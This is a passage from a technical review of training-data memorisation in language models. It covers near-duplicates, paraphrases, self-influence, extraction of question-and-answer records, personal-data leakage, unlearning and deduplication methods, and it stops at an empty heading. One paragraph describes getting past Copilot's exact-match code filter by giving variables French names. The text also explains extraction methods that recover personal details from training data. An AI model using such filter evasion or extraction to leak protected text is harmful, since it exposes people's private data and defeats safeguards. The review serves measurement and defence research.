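Extraction scores also include passages that a model completes only because the ending is common. Tiwari and colleagues proposed prior-aware memorisation in February 2026 to filter these out without training a second model. Given a beginning *p* and an ending *s*, a passage from the training data counts as memorised if it meets two conditions:

$$P(s \mid p) > m \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > k$$

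The first means that the model is reasonably likely to produce the ending after its real beginning, and the second that it is much more likely to do so than after an arbitrary one. To estimate *P(s)*, the researchers average the probability of the ending over thousands of beginnings drawn at random from the training data. They set the threshold *k* using stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration".

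The ratio was only 3 for the phrase "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski", because the name of the Watergate prosecutor is fairly likely in many contexts. It was 1,560 for a line naming a particular computer power supply. On the largest Llama and OPT models tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that an extraction test would label as memorised failed the stricter criterion.

How near-duplicates affect this ratio depends on which part they share with the original. If many texts have the same ending after different beginnings, *P(s)* rises and the ratio falls, so the passage looks common. If near-duplicates keep both parts almost intact, the ending still depends on its beginning and the passage still looks memorised. The metric therefore cannot show whether the model learned a passage from exact copies or close variants.

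The near-duplicates that Tiwari and colleagues tested were very distant, sharing only 20% of their tokens with the original. They trained small GPT-2 models on 1,000 documents, starting with 180 near-duplicates of a target sequence and no exact copies. In each of six steps, they replaced 30 near-duplicates with ten exact copies, ending with 60 exact copies and no near-duplicates. Doing this for 25 target sequences took 175 models.

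When Tiwari and colleagues replaced near-duplicates with exact copies, both their prior-aware ratio and counterfactual memorisation rose. Counterfactual memorisation is the difference between a model's performance on a text with and without that text in its training data. For the comparison models, they removed the exact copies but kept the near-duplicates. They take the result as evidence that their ratio distinguishes memorisation from generalisation based on similar texts.

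The experiment does not give a value for ρ, and at least part of the rise in the ratio may simply reflect more exposure to the target text rather than less reliance on generalisation. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, copies with 75% of their tokens replaced had a ρ of 0.08. At that rate, 180 near-duplicates would count as about 14 exact copies, so moving to 60 exact copies would increase the model's effective exposure more than fourfold.

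Tiwari and colleagues also found that the share of extractable sequences meeting their criterion generally fell as models grew. They suggest that larger models reproduce more text by generalising from common or near-duplicate material. In a set of sequences that each occur exactly once in the Pile, about 40% of the extractable ones failed the criterion. These sequences may still have near-duplicates, which the researchers did not search for. It is still unknown how much of this text the models learned from close variants and how much they could predict because it was ordinary.

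## Whether paraphrases count

Replacing tokens in a copy changes its wording and often its meaning, while a paraphrase keeps the meaning, so paraphrases can help show whether memorisation depends on wording or meaning. If a model trains on nine rewordings of a text, does it become more likely to reproduce the original wording, or do the rewordings help only where they share words with the original?

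Training on paraphrases should make a model slightly more likely to reproduce the original text. If a model trains on several paraphrases of the ferry record that all give the departure time, it should also assign "seven" a higher probability in the original sentence. But the paraphrases don't make "returns before dark" more likely than "is back by nightfall". If a passage has ten points where two wordings are equally good, a model that has learned the content perfectly, but not the wording, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of sampling the exact text.

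### Substitutes that fit the sentence

Shilov and colleagues ran two tests of whether paraphrases count. In the first, they replaced the same number of tokens either with words that fit the sentence or with random ones. The table gives ρ for GPT-Neo 1.3B, where ρ is the effect of an edited copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact copy.

| Tokens replaced (of 100) | ρ, fitting substitutes | ρ, random substitutes |
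|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

When ten tokens are replaced, using fitting substitutes raises ρ by 0.11, but replacing five more tokens in the same way lowers it by 0.13. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that shared tokens matter more than shared meaning. At 20 replacements, however, the choice of substitute still makes a difference of 0.11 to ρ, while replacing five more tokens lowers it by only 0.05.

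Even that difference may have little to do with meaning. A substitute that fits the sentence can still change its facts, as "Sydney" does in place of "Oster", so the test mostly compares fluent copies with disrupted ones. A random word is probably also a worse context for the words that follow it, which could lower ρ even if meaning plays no part.

Shilov and colleagues also tested nonsensical canaries, sampled at a temperature of 5, which have hardly any meaning to preserve. Their values of ρ were much the same as those of the coherent canaries. If shared meaning added much to the effect of shared wording, the coherent canaries should have had clearly higher values.

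### Paraphrases by three models

In the second test, three language models each wrote nine paraphrases of every canary, and GPT-Neo 1.3B trained on these together with the original. The table compares the paraphrases with copies with random replacements. The last three columns show the average number of the original's single tokens, two-token sequences and four-token sequences that also occurred in the copy.

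| Copies | ρ | Single tokens | Two-token sequences | Four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 | 37 | 17 | 7.7 |
| Paraphrases by Mistral-7B | 0.21 | 56 | 31 | 15.5 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 0.34 | 73 | 48 | 29.4 |
| 25 random replacements | 0.29 | 88 | 63 | 32.8 |
| 20 random replacements | 0.34 | 90 | 70 | 41.8 |
| 15 random replacements | 0.43 | 93 | 77 | 52.7 |

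Nine paraphrases by Llama-3 had about the same effect as one extra exact copy, and nine by GPT-4o had about the same effect as three. A copy with 15 random words in it, which badly damage the meaning, had a larger effect than any of the paraphrases. Paraphrases that shared more wording with the original had a higher ρ.

Overlap alone does not fully explain the GPT-4o result. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared less wording with the original than copies with 25 random replacements did, on all three measures, yet their ρ was higher (0.34 against 0.29). The difference could be a small effect of meaning. It could also be an effect of fluency, since copies with 25 *fitting* replacements had a ρ of 0.40, even though they should keep about as many four-token sequences as copies with 25 random ones.

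The Llama-3 paraphrases also show no sign that shared meaning adds to memorisation. They had a ρ of 0.13, while copies with 50 tokens replaced by fitting substitutes had a ρ of 0.19, even though those copies should keep slightly fewer of the original's four-token sequences (about six). The comparison is imperfect because the edited copies also keep their surviving tokens in the original order, and a paraphrase may not.

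The Hubble models, which Wei and colleagues trained from scratch, provide evidence from pretraining. The researchers took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, such as two versions of a headline, and inserted one of each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. With four or more copies, the models preferred the version they had trained on, which suggests that they retained some of the wording and not only the meaning.

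### How to separate wording from meaning

Comparing three paraphrasers can show a trend in ρ but not that overlap causes it. Three values of ρ would fall in the same order as overlap one time in six by chance. The small spread between repeated runs (0.01 to 0.02) suggests that the differences between the paraphrasers are real. However, GPT-4o is also the most capable of the three models, so its paraphrases may have preserved the meaning best. In that case ρ would rise with faithfulness as well as with overlap, and the experiment could not separate their effects.

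A better design would hold overlap constant and vary the meaning. For each paraphrase, the researcher would write a partner text that shares the same runs of words with the original but says something else:

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Original | The green ferry leaves Oster harbour for Brindle Island every morning at seven and returns before dark except on Sundays. |
| Paraphrase | Every day but Sunday, the green ferry leaves Oster harbour at 7 a.m. for Brindle and is back by nightfall. |
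| Partner | Repainted late last spring, the green ferry leaves Oster harbour only for repairs and carries no passengers or freight now. |

The paraphrase and its partner are both 20 words long, and both contain the run "the green ferry leaves Oster harbour", so each shares three four-word sequences with the original. In a full experiment, the researcher would also match the two texts on shorter sequences and check that they are about equally predictable under the starting model. In one arm, the model would train on the original and nine paraphrases, and in the other, on the original and nine partners. If meaning counts, ρ should be higher in the first arm.

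The researcher would repeat this at several levels of overlap, such as 5, 15 and 30 shared four-token sequences out of 97. The lowest level is the most informative, because if a paraphrase shares almost no wording with the original, its effect is very unlikely to come from overlap. In Shilov and colleagues' setup, three levels, two arms and five sets of canaries would take 30 runs, or about 60 GPU-hours, plus 100 GPU-hours for the exact-copy runs. If ρ varied between runs as little as it did in their study, a difference in ρ of 0.05 between the arms would be easy to detect.

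### Do larger models treat translations as duplicates?

Shilov and colleagues ran the paraphrase test only on GPT-Neo 1.3B, and they caution that meaning might matter more in larger models trained from scratch. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect this. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, they argue that semantic duplicates (texts that say the same thing in different words or languages) act more and more like exact duplicates as models become more capable.

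Kazdan and colleagues' main evidence comes from gradients. A text's gradient sets the direction in which training on it adjusts the model's weights, so texts with similar gradients reinforce each other. They took 1,000 English web documents of up to 2,000 tokens and made six altered versions of each. Three were translations into Chinese, French and German. Of the other three, one had about 5% of its characters changed, one had about 5% of its words missing, and one had every other letter capitalised. For a range of models, they measured the cosine similarity between each document's gradient and that of each altered version, and compared it with the similarity between the gradients of unrelated English documents.

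In the weaker models, the gradients mostly reflected surface features such as language and capitalisation, and several kinds of altered text were no more similar to their originals than unrelated English documents were to each other. In the more capable models, the altered versions were consistently more similar to their originals than unrelated documents were to each other. The same change occurred during training. Early on, the similarity scores barely separated altered versions from unrelated documents (an AUC near 0.5), but the separation improved as training continued, and it improved in fewer steps in larger models.

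This is good evidence that capable models learn some of the same things from a text and its translation, but weaker evidence that a translation is nearly as good as a copy. An exact copy has a cosine similarity of 1 with its original, whereas a translation passes the test by scoring higher than an unrelated document, which it could do with a similarity far below 1. A translation also shares its original's topic, names and numbers, so a comparison with different documents on the same topic would have been more demanding.

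Kazdan and colleagues use a simple model to show what such similarity would mean for a whole corpus. Suppose a corpus contains *n* texts drawn evenly from *K* distinct meanings, and let *a* be the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the training signals of two texts with the same meaning. The corpus is then worth about as much as this number of independent texts:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + a\,(n-1)/K}$$

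A corpus of a million texts with 100,000 meanings is equivalent to a million independent texts if *a* is 0, about 500,000 if *a* is 0.1, and about 91,000 if *a* is 1. If *a* rises with capability, the same corpus is effectively less varied for a more capable model.

The group also examined how often texts with similar meanings occur. They took 192 million documents from a corpus that its developers had already deduplicated and ran them through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbour in samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents. Neighbours grew closer at a steady, predictable rate in samples of up to about a million documents, but much faster beyond 10 million. In a corpus of 44 million machine-written documents, this departure from the trend came at about a tenth of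 the sample size.

To measure the harm, Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 to 344 million weights on documents drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small pools hardly affected the smaller models but increasingly raised the loss of the larger ones. The runs repeated documents exactly, because they could not afford to train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates. They call exact repeats a worst-case stand-in for such duplicates, so the runs don't measure how much harm paraphrases or translations would do.

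These experiments concern redundancy, or how much a model gains from a text when it has already trained on one with the same meaning. None of them measured verbatim recall. A French translation shares few tokens with its English original and can't teach a model which of several English phrasings the author chose. It may teach the model the content, which lowers the loss on the original and could raise the original's score on a membership test. Both groups' findings can therefore be correct. Meaning may increasingly determine what a text adds to training, while wording still determines whether the model can recite it. A direct test would measure ρ for paraphrases and translations in models of increasing size.

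### Learning the content without the wording

Paraphrases do much better when the measure is knowledge of facts rather than verbatim recall. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted passages with new facts into the training data of OLMo-7B, an open model, either as exact duplicates or as paraphrases. They then tracked the probability the model gave to the key words in test sentences about those facts. Exact duplicates raised this probability more at first, but the model also forgot the facts faster. When the test ended, at 2,000 training steps, duplicates and paraphrases had produced similar gains.

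Wei and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained Hubble models on paraphrases of the inserted texts. The models did not generalise to the original examples, but the personal facts in them could still be extracted. Extraction had a success rate of 89% for the model with 8 billion weights, compared with 100% after training on the original wording. The model with one billion weights failed when it had to generate the facts itself, which is consistent with larger models learning more from paraphrases.

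*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on semantic duplicates of test questions also raised its benchmark score. Fine-tuning on texts that only shared the questions' topic did not, so the gain came from repeated content rather than practice in the subject. The researchers searched 1% of the pretraining data and all of the fine-tuning data of the open model Olmo 3, and estimated the natural rate of such duplicates at 4 items in 10,000.

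A model can also reveal training data in different words. *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of memorisation: verbatim memorisation repeats the text, paraphrase memorisation rewords it, and idea memorisation condenses its information. One of its examples is a message from a pregnant patient that includes her age, height and weight. A model prompted with the message only up to her age has memorised something if it adds her height and weight, but has only summarised the prompt if it writes that a 20-year-old woman has felt unwell for a month.

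Exact-match tests miss the second and third kinds, which matters when developers try to suppress memorised text. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) tested a method that adjusts a model's internal state during generation whenever a detector flags likely recitation. They applied it to Pythia 2.8B at different strengths. They counted both exact reproductions and inexact outputs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of the true text.

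| Strength of suppression | Exact reproduction | Similar in meaning but not exact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 30.7% | 84.2% |
| 1 | 24.8% | 35.6% | 60.4% |
| 3 | 14.1% | 29.9% | 44.0% |
| 30 | 4.6% | 19.8% | 24.4% |

At the weakest setting, exact reproduction fell by more than half while the share of similar but inexact outputs rose. The total still fell by 24 percentage points, so the most likely explanation for the rise is that some exact copies became inexact ones. Many of these may be near-verbatim rather than true rewordings, because embedding similarity also reflects shared words. Zhang and colleagues add that the measure can't distinguish leaked information from ordinary similarity. Stronger suppression reduced both kinds of output but may have made the text worse.

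*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives a clearer example of a model retaining content after it has largely stopped producing the original wording. It examines unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget chosen texts without retraining it from scratch. The researchers asked a model for the name of a fictional author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. Unlearning had largely stopped the model from producing the sentence that used to contain the answer. But when given that sentence up to the name, the model still filled in the name with high accuracy.

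Suppressing verbatim output can also remove content. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a different unlearning method cut exact matches from nearly 100% to zero in both English and Dutch, and average BLEU scores from close to 1 to between 0.15 and 0.20. Scores for similarity of style and content, including the fictional world of a story, also dropped sharply. Because exact matches can fall to zero whether or not the content remains, a test of suppression needs a separate measure of content. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) uses two scores, one for how closely a model's continuation matches the text and one for how many of the text's facts the model retains.

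## Question-and-answer records: higher extraction, lower self-influence

Question-and-answer pairs are more realistic training records than canaries. Companies often fine-tune models on them, and anyone who can guess the question can use it as a prompt. Meeus and colleagues compared two measures of memorisation on such records and got conflicting results. When near-duplicates of an answer were also in the training data, the model reproduced that answer much better, but leaving the answer itself out of training made less difference.

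### The experiment

The records came from Natural Questions, a public dataset of questions that people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia. Meeus and colleagues drew 1,000 records at random and put each in their dataset once. They drew another 100 and included five versions of each, the original and four copies with the same question but one token of the answer replaced by a random token. That made 1,500 records, a third of which were in these groups of five.

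The researchers fine-tuned GPT-Neo 1.3B for three passes through the data, in batches of 50 records of at most 100 tokens each. Training on the full dataset takes only 90 steps, so it was practical to train 1,000 separate models. They included each record in each model's training data with probability one half, so each model trained on about 750 records and each record was used to train about 500 models. They used these models to measure influence.

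To measure extraction, the researchers prompted a model trained on all 1,500 records with only a question. They generated an answer by greedy decoding and scored it against the original with BLEU.

### Measuring influence

The influence of a record $x_i$ on a record $x_t$ is the amount by which training on $x_i$ lowers the model's loss on $x_t$, averaged over many models:

$$\mathcal{I}(x_i \Rightarrow x_t) = \mathbb{E}_{D:\,x_i \notin D}\big[\mathcal{L}_D(x_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D:\,x_i \in D}\big[\mathcal{L}_D(x_t)\big]$$

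Here $\mathcal{L}_D(x_t)$ is the loss on $x_t$ of a model trained on dataset *D*. The first average is over models trained without $x_i$, and the second is over models trained with it. A positive value means that training on $x_i$ helps the model predict $x_t$. When $x_i$ and $x_t$ are the same record, the value is that record's self-influence, also known as counterfactual memorisation.

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021; not the group that studied suppression) adapted the definition from work on image classifiers. They measured accuracy, the share of tokens that the model's top prediction got right, so they subtracted in the opposite order. For each of three corpora, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of its documents.

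Averaging over many models, each trained on a random selection of records, keeps chance differences between training runs from drowning out the effect of a single record. Training just two models that differ in that record would be simpler, but would not average out those differences. The same models can be reused for every record, so Meeus and colleagues needed only 1,000 models to estimate the influence for all 2.25 million pairs.

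| Average for each group | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| BLEU score of the generated answer | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second-largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

A fall of 1.41 in the loss means that the typical probability of a correct token rose to about four times its earlier value, and a fall of 0.495 means that it rose to about 1.6 times. Judged by self-influence, then, the model had memorised the unique records far more strongly. But it hardly reproduced their answers, and its answers to the questions with near-duplicates scored five times as high as its answers to the unique ones.

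Guessing cannot explain those scores, because Meeus and colleagues also tested 100 questions that the model had not trained on, and the BLEU scores for those questions stayed low throughout training. Scores for records with near-duplicates varied widely, however, with a standard deviation of 0.313, so the model reproduced some answers closely and others barely.

### Why self-influence falls

Each additional copy of a text usually lowers the loss by less than the one before. In this invented example, a model's loss on an answer depends only on the number of copies in the training data.

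| Copies in training | Loss | Typical probability of a correct token | Fall in loss from the latest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.05 | n/a |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

A unique record goes from no copies to one, so its self-influence is 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4. Now give the record four near-duplicates, count each as a full copy, and include each in half of the models at random. One model in 16 has none of the four, four in 16 have one, six have two, four have three and one has all four. The original is the first copy in some models and the fifth in others, and its average effect is

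$$\frac{1(1.4) + 4(0.6) + 6(0.3) + 4(0.15) + 1(0.05)}{16} \approx 0.39$$

This record has less than a third of the unique record's self-influence. But the whole dataset contains five copies of it, and a model trained on that dataset has a loss of 0.5 on the record instead of 1.6. This gives correct tokens a typical probability of 0.61 instead of 0.20, high enough for greedy decoding to choose them most of the time. At 0.20, it would often choose other tokens.

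The comparison group is a problem because, although its models trained without the original record, 15 in 16 of them trained on at least one near-duplicate of it. Cooper and colleagues call near-duplicates "functionally members" of the training data, and count a text as unseen only if the data contains nothing within a chosen distance of it. By that standard, only one in 16 of the comparison models had not seen the record.

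Self-influence is working as intended here. Zhang and colleagues designed it to filter out common text, such as templates and stock phrases, and to pick out details that a model could have learned from only one document. As they expected, near-duplicates lowered the score. In RealNews, a corpus of news articles, they identified about 38,000 documents with near-duplicates, and among these the correlation between a document's score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39. Some of the lowest-scoring documents were formulaic articles about stock options that differed in little more than the company and the price.

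Self-influence measures what one record adds, given everything else in the data. Meeus and colleagues object to using it to measure what a model might leak, and their evidence on that point is strong.

The score of a record with near-duplicates also depends on how the researchers sample the data. If each model in the invented example trained on a quarter of the records, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, the comparison group would contain fewer near-duplicates, and the self-influence would be 0.77 instead of 0.39. If all four near-duplicates were always present, the score would be 0.05. The unique record would score 1.4 in every case.

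If a company deletes one person's record but overlooks variants of it, retraining on the remaining data would change the model's loss on that record very little. Shilov and colleagues see the same problem in unlearning. Developers usually give an unlearning method a list of texts to forget and then test it on exactly those texts, so near-duplicates missing from the list can preserve what the method was supposed to remove.

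One remedy is to measure the influence of the whole family at once, by comparing models that trained on all five versions with models that trained on none. In the example, the loss would fall from 3.0 to 0.5, giving a family influence of 2.5. The duplicated record would then rank above the unique record, whose influence is 1.4, as it does for extraction. This would need no further training, because about 31 of the 1,000 models should have trained on all five versions of any given record, and about 31 on none. About 31 more should have trained on the four near-duplicates without the original, which would show how much a model learns about the record from the near-duplicates alone. Meeus and colleagues report neither comparison.

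### Finding near-duplicates from their influence

Meeus and colleagues instead looked at how influence is distributed. A typical unique record had far more influence on itself than any other record did. For the record with near-duplicates that they plotted, the five largest influences came from the original and its four edited copies, and were similar in size. They summarise this difference with the Top-1 Influence Margin, which is the largest influence divided by the second-largest.

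The ratio separates the two groups better than self-influence does. It averaged 9.1 for unique records (standard deviation 1.1) and 1.3 for records with near-duplicates (standard deviation 0.3), so the groups hardly overlap.

However, the ratio of 9.1 probably reflects the number of models more than anything about the records. Some unrelated records will, by chance, be in the same models as the target more often than not, and will be credited with part of the target's own effect. With 1,000 models, this error has a standard deviation of about 3% of the target's self-influence (1/√1000). The largest of 1,499 such errors should be about 3.35 times that, or 11%. So even if no other record influenced the target, the ratio would be about 9.4 with 1,000 models and about 19 with 4,000. This error does not explain the low ratio of 1.3, because the near-duplicates' influence was well above the noise.

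The researchers tested whether the ratio works on natural near-duplicates using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained 1,000 image classifiers on random selections from 20,000 of the photographs. They looked for low ratios only among images with above-median self-influence, because noise alone can bring the ratio close to 1 when nothing has much influence on an image. The image with the lowest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, and a nearly identical photograph influenced it by almost the same amount, 0.6681. The five images with the next-lowest ratios also had visible near-duplicates.

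Six images show that the pattern occurs outside an artificial dataset, but not how many near-duplicates the ratio would miss or how often a low ratio has some other cause. A classifier has no text to reproduce, so this check covers influence but not extraction.

Zhang and colleagues had found a similar case in news text. A Reuters report in their training data also appeared in their test set, differing only in having "http" instead of "https" in its address. The training copy's influence on the test copy was 0.378, the same as its self-influence. They also noticed that templated articles had little influence on one another, because many similar articles shared the effect.

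### Did the edits increase recall?

The fivefold rise in BLEU can't show that slightly altered copies are especially good at making a model recite a text, because the model trained more often on the records that had them. Over three passes, it trained three times on each unique record and 15 times on each record with near-duplicates, including three times on the exact original. Each edit changed a single token, so nearly all of the answer was the same each time.

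The study did not test five exact copies. In Shilov and colleagues' canary tests, exact copies gave higher BLEU scores than copies with one replaced token. If the same holds for question-and-answer records, five exact copies would score at least 0.363. The experiment therefore shows that near-duplicates act as repeats, and gives no reason to think that editing a record makes a model reproduce it better.

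The missing arm would take little extra compute. Adding 100 records, each in five identical copies, would lengthen the training of one full model from 90 steps to 120. The researchers could then compare records that appeared in training three times, 15 times with edits, and 15 times without edits.

The set-up probably made extraction easier than it would be in ordinary fine-tuning. All five versions had the same question, so the prompt was an exact duplicate. The learning rate was also ten times the one Shilov and colleagues used for the same model, and the dataset was tiny. The BLEU score of 0.363 is therefore better read as evidence of a difference between the groups than as an estimate of how much a company's model would leak.

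Some of the answers may also have appeared in the model's pretraining corpus, the Pile, which includes Wikipedia. Random selection makes this unlikely to explain the difference between the groups, but the counts of three and 15 cover only exposure during fine-tuning. Determining how much fine-tuning contributed for a single answer would require a comparison with the original GPT-Neo, or with a model trained on none of the five versions.

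### The sea-bass answer

Meeus and colleagues print one generated answer from the group with near-duplicates, to a question about where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from. According to the original answer, a fish wholesaler called Lee Lantz invented it in 1977. Two more sentences explain why he wanted a new name and which alternatives he considered.

The model reproduced those two sentences, 31 words in all, without error. It also reproduced most of the sentence before them, but named the inventor as John L. L. Smith and put the invention in the 1960s.

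The random edits probably didn't cause these mistakes. The answer is about 70 tokens long, and the name and the year account for about four of those. The chance that any of the four edits fell on one of those tokens is about one in five, and the other copies would still have had the right token there. More likely, the mistakes occurred because names and years are hard to predict from context. Once a sentence about a marketing name has begun, many of its words follow naturally, but nothing in the context suggests "Lantz".

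#### Was it verbatim?

The answer contained 31 consecutive copied words but was not verbatim as a whole. It therefore fails an exact-match test on the full answer, although a search for copied passages finds the 31 words. They amount to about 40 tokens, somewhat short of the 50 that Cooper gives as the minimum for claiming extraction.

Near-verbatim tests do not give a clear verdict either. The paper gives the answer a BLEU score of 0.499, well below the 0.75 at which Ippolito and colleagues count an output as memorised. But the standard formula, applied to the words of the two answers as printed, gives about 0.81, above that threshold. The researchers may have scored a longer output than the one they print, or split the text differently. A yes-or-no verdict can therefore depend heavily on the details of the scoring.

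A threshold based on unseen questions would be less arbitrary. Cooper and colleagues propose scoring a set of comparable texts that the model has not trained on, and counting a text as memorised only if it scores higher than nearly all of them. With 100 unseen questions, the threshold could be the fifth-highest of their BLEU scores. If the questions are truly comparable, another unseen question would exceed it at most 5% of the time. Meeus and colleagues tested 100 unseen questions, which would be enough to set this threshold. Applying it to the 100 answers with near-duplicates would show how many the model had memorised, which can't be determined from their average of 0.363.

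Greedy decoding also reveals only one of the answers a model might give. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, add up the probabilities of all the continuations that lie within a set distance of the true one:

$$p_{\text{near}} = \sum_{v:\; d(v,\,s)\,\le\,\varepsilon} P(v \mid p)$$

Here *s* is the true continuation, *p* is the prompt, *d* is a distance such as Levenshtein distance, and ε is the number of edits allowed. For the *Great Gatsby* passage described earlier, allowing close versions raised the probability from 0.143 to at least 0.358. The method also let the group extract 2.57% of Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B, up from 1.42%.

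The same approach could show how close the model came to giving the right name. After the words "wholesaler named", "Lee Lantz" might have been only slightly less probable than "John", or it might have had almost no probability. The greedy output is the same in both cases, but in the first, someone who sampled a few dozen answers would probably see the true name.

Exact matching is also a weak safeguard. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had a filter that blocked suggestions matching public code, and the filter stopped Copilot from completing a well-known function from the video game *Quake*. When Ippolito and colleagues gave some variables in the prompt French names, Copilot completed the function with French names too, and the filter did not block it.

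#### Was it a leak?

In copyright disputes, the 31 copied words matter more than the wrong name, but for privacy, whether the name is right often matters more. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, define a targeted leak as recovering the correct link between a person and a detail, such as a patient's name and date of birth, so a valid-looking date is not enough. Under this definition, the sea-bass answer leaks neither the inventor's name nor the year, however closely the rest follows the original.

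Models produce many plausible personal details. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), GPT-Neo 1.3B generated an average of 1,632 different email-like strings per run, of which only 27 were real addresses from its training data. Of 939 phone numbers, 15 were real. Counting every string in the right format would have overestimated the leak about sixtyfold.

A similarity score such as BLEU can overstate or understate a privacy leak. Changing only the name in a long answer barely lowers the score, although the name may be the only sensitive part. An answer that gives the right name but words everything else differently scores close to zero. A privacy test should therefore check the sensitive value separately, as Noor and colleagues did when they counted an output only if it contained the exact email address or phone number.

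The kind of detail matters too. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic data increased the leakage of every type of personal detail tested. On real data, names remained at risk, but fine-tuned models sometimes revealed fewer dates and postal codes than the original model did. Dates and postal codes follow common patterns, so a model can get some right without having memorised them. For the same reason, a correct answer of "Lee Lantz" would have been much stronger evidence of memorisation than a correct decade.

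A model can expose a person even if it gets their name wrong. If the record were a patient's question and a doctor's reply, the sentences the model reproduced correctly might contain the diagnosis, and whoever typed in the question might already know who the patient was.

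## Finding and removing near-duplicates in training corpora

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, is the most direct defence against memorisation caused by repetition, but developers mostly do it to avoid wasting computing time and to control which documents a model trains on more than once. Their tools therefore look for nearly identical documents and long identical passages, and leave many other near-duplicates in place.

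### Searching for identical passages

A corpus of a billion tokens has about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs of positions at which a repeated passage could begin, far too many to compare one by one. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, avoided this with a suffix array, a sorted list that puts repeated passages next to each other. The method has five steps:

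1. Join all the documents into one long sequence.
2. For every position, take the text from there to the end of the sequence. Each of these texts is a suffix.
3. Sort the suffixes alphabetically.
4. Compare each suffix with the next one in the list. If they share at least their first 50 tokens, that passage occurs twice.
5. Delete the repeated passage from one of the documents.

The word "banana" has six suffixes, which in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The neighbours "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in the word. A suffix array stores only the starting positions (6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3), which saves a lot of space. Even so, the array for C4, a 350-gigabyte collection of web pages, was 1.5 terabytes. Building it took just under 12 hours on a machine with 96 processor cores.

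Unrelated texts often share runs of fewer than ten tokens, but Lee and colleagues read a sample of 25-token matches and found no false alarms. To be cautious, they doubled that length and set the minimum match at 50 tokens.

Near-duplicate passages can easily fall short of a long exact-match threshold. If two otherwise different web pages share an 80-token passage except for the token at position 41, their longest exact match within that passage is 40 tokens.

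| Part of the passage | Length | Same on both pages | Reaches 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1 to 40 | 40 | Yes | No |
| Token 41 | 1 | No | No |
| Tokens 42 to 80 | 39 | Yes | No |

The pages match on 79 of the 80 tokens, but the search finds nothing. A change anywhere from the 31st to the 50th token would also prevent a match. In a 100-token passage, a single replacement always leaves a matching run of at least 50 tokens, but two can prevent a match. Such small edits barely reduce memorisation. In the canary tests, a copy with one token in 100 replaced had about 90% of the effect of an exact copy.

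### Searching for similar documents

MinHash tolerates small edits because it compares how much of their text two documents share, not whether they have a long run in common. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a typical version:

1. Convert each document into the set of all five-character strings it contains. "Ferry at" gives "Ferry", "erry ", "rry a" and "ry at".
2. Apply 112 hash functions to every string in the set, and keep the smallest result from each function. These 112 numbers are the document's signature.
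3. Divide the signature into 14 bands of eight numbers. If two documents have the same eight numbers in any band, treat them as a candidate pair.
4. Estimate the similarity of each candidate pair from their signatures, and discard pairs below 0.8.
5. Link the remaining pairs into clusters and keep one document from each.

The similarity in question is the Jaccard index, the number of strings that two documents share divided by the number that occur in either. For any one hash function, each string in the combined set is equally likely to give the smallest result. The two documents get the same number when that string is in both, so the chance of agreement equals their Jaccard index, *s*. All eight numbers in a band agree with probability *s*⁸, and the chance of at least one agreeing band is

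$$1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

With 14 bands of 8 hash values, the chance that MinHash flags two documents as possible near-duplicates is 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 56% at 0.7, 92% at 0.8 and over 99.9% at 0.9. Using more hash values makes the cut-off sharper. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20, which gives 30% at 0.7 and 99.5% at 0.8.

MinHash compares whole documents, so it can miss a short passage repeated within longer ones. If the two 80-token passages were complete documents, they would share 71 of their 81 distinct five-token sequences, a similarity of 0.88, and MinHash would probably catch them. If they were instead inside two unrelated 1,000-token pages, the pages would share 71 of their 1,921 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.04, and neither MinHash nor a 50-token search would find the repeat.

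### Searching for similar meanings

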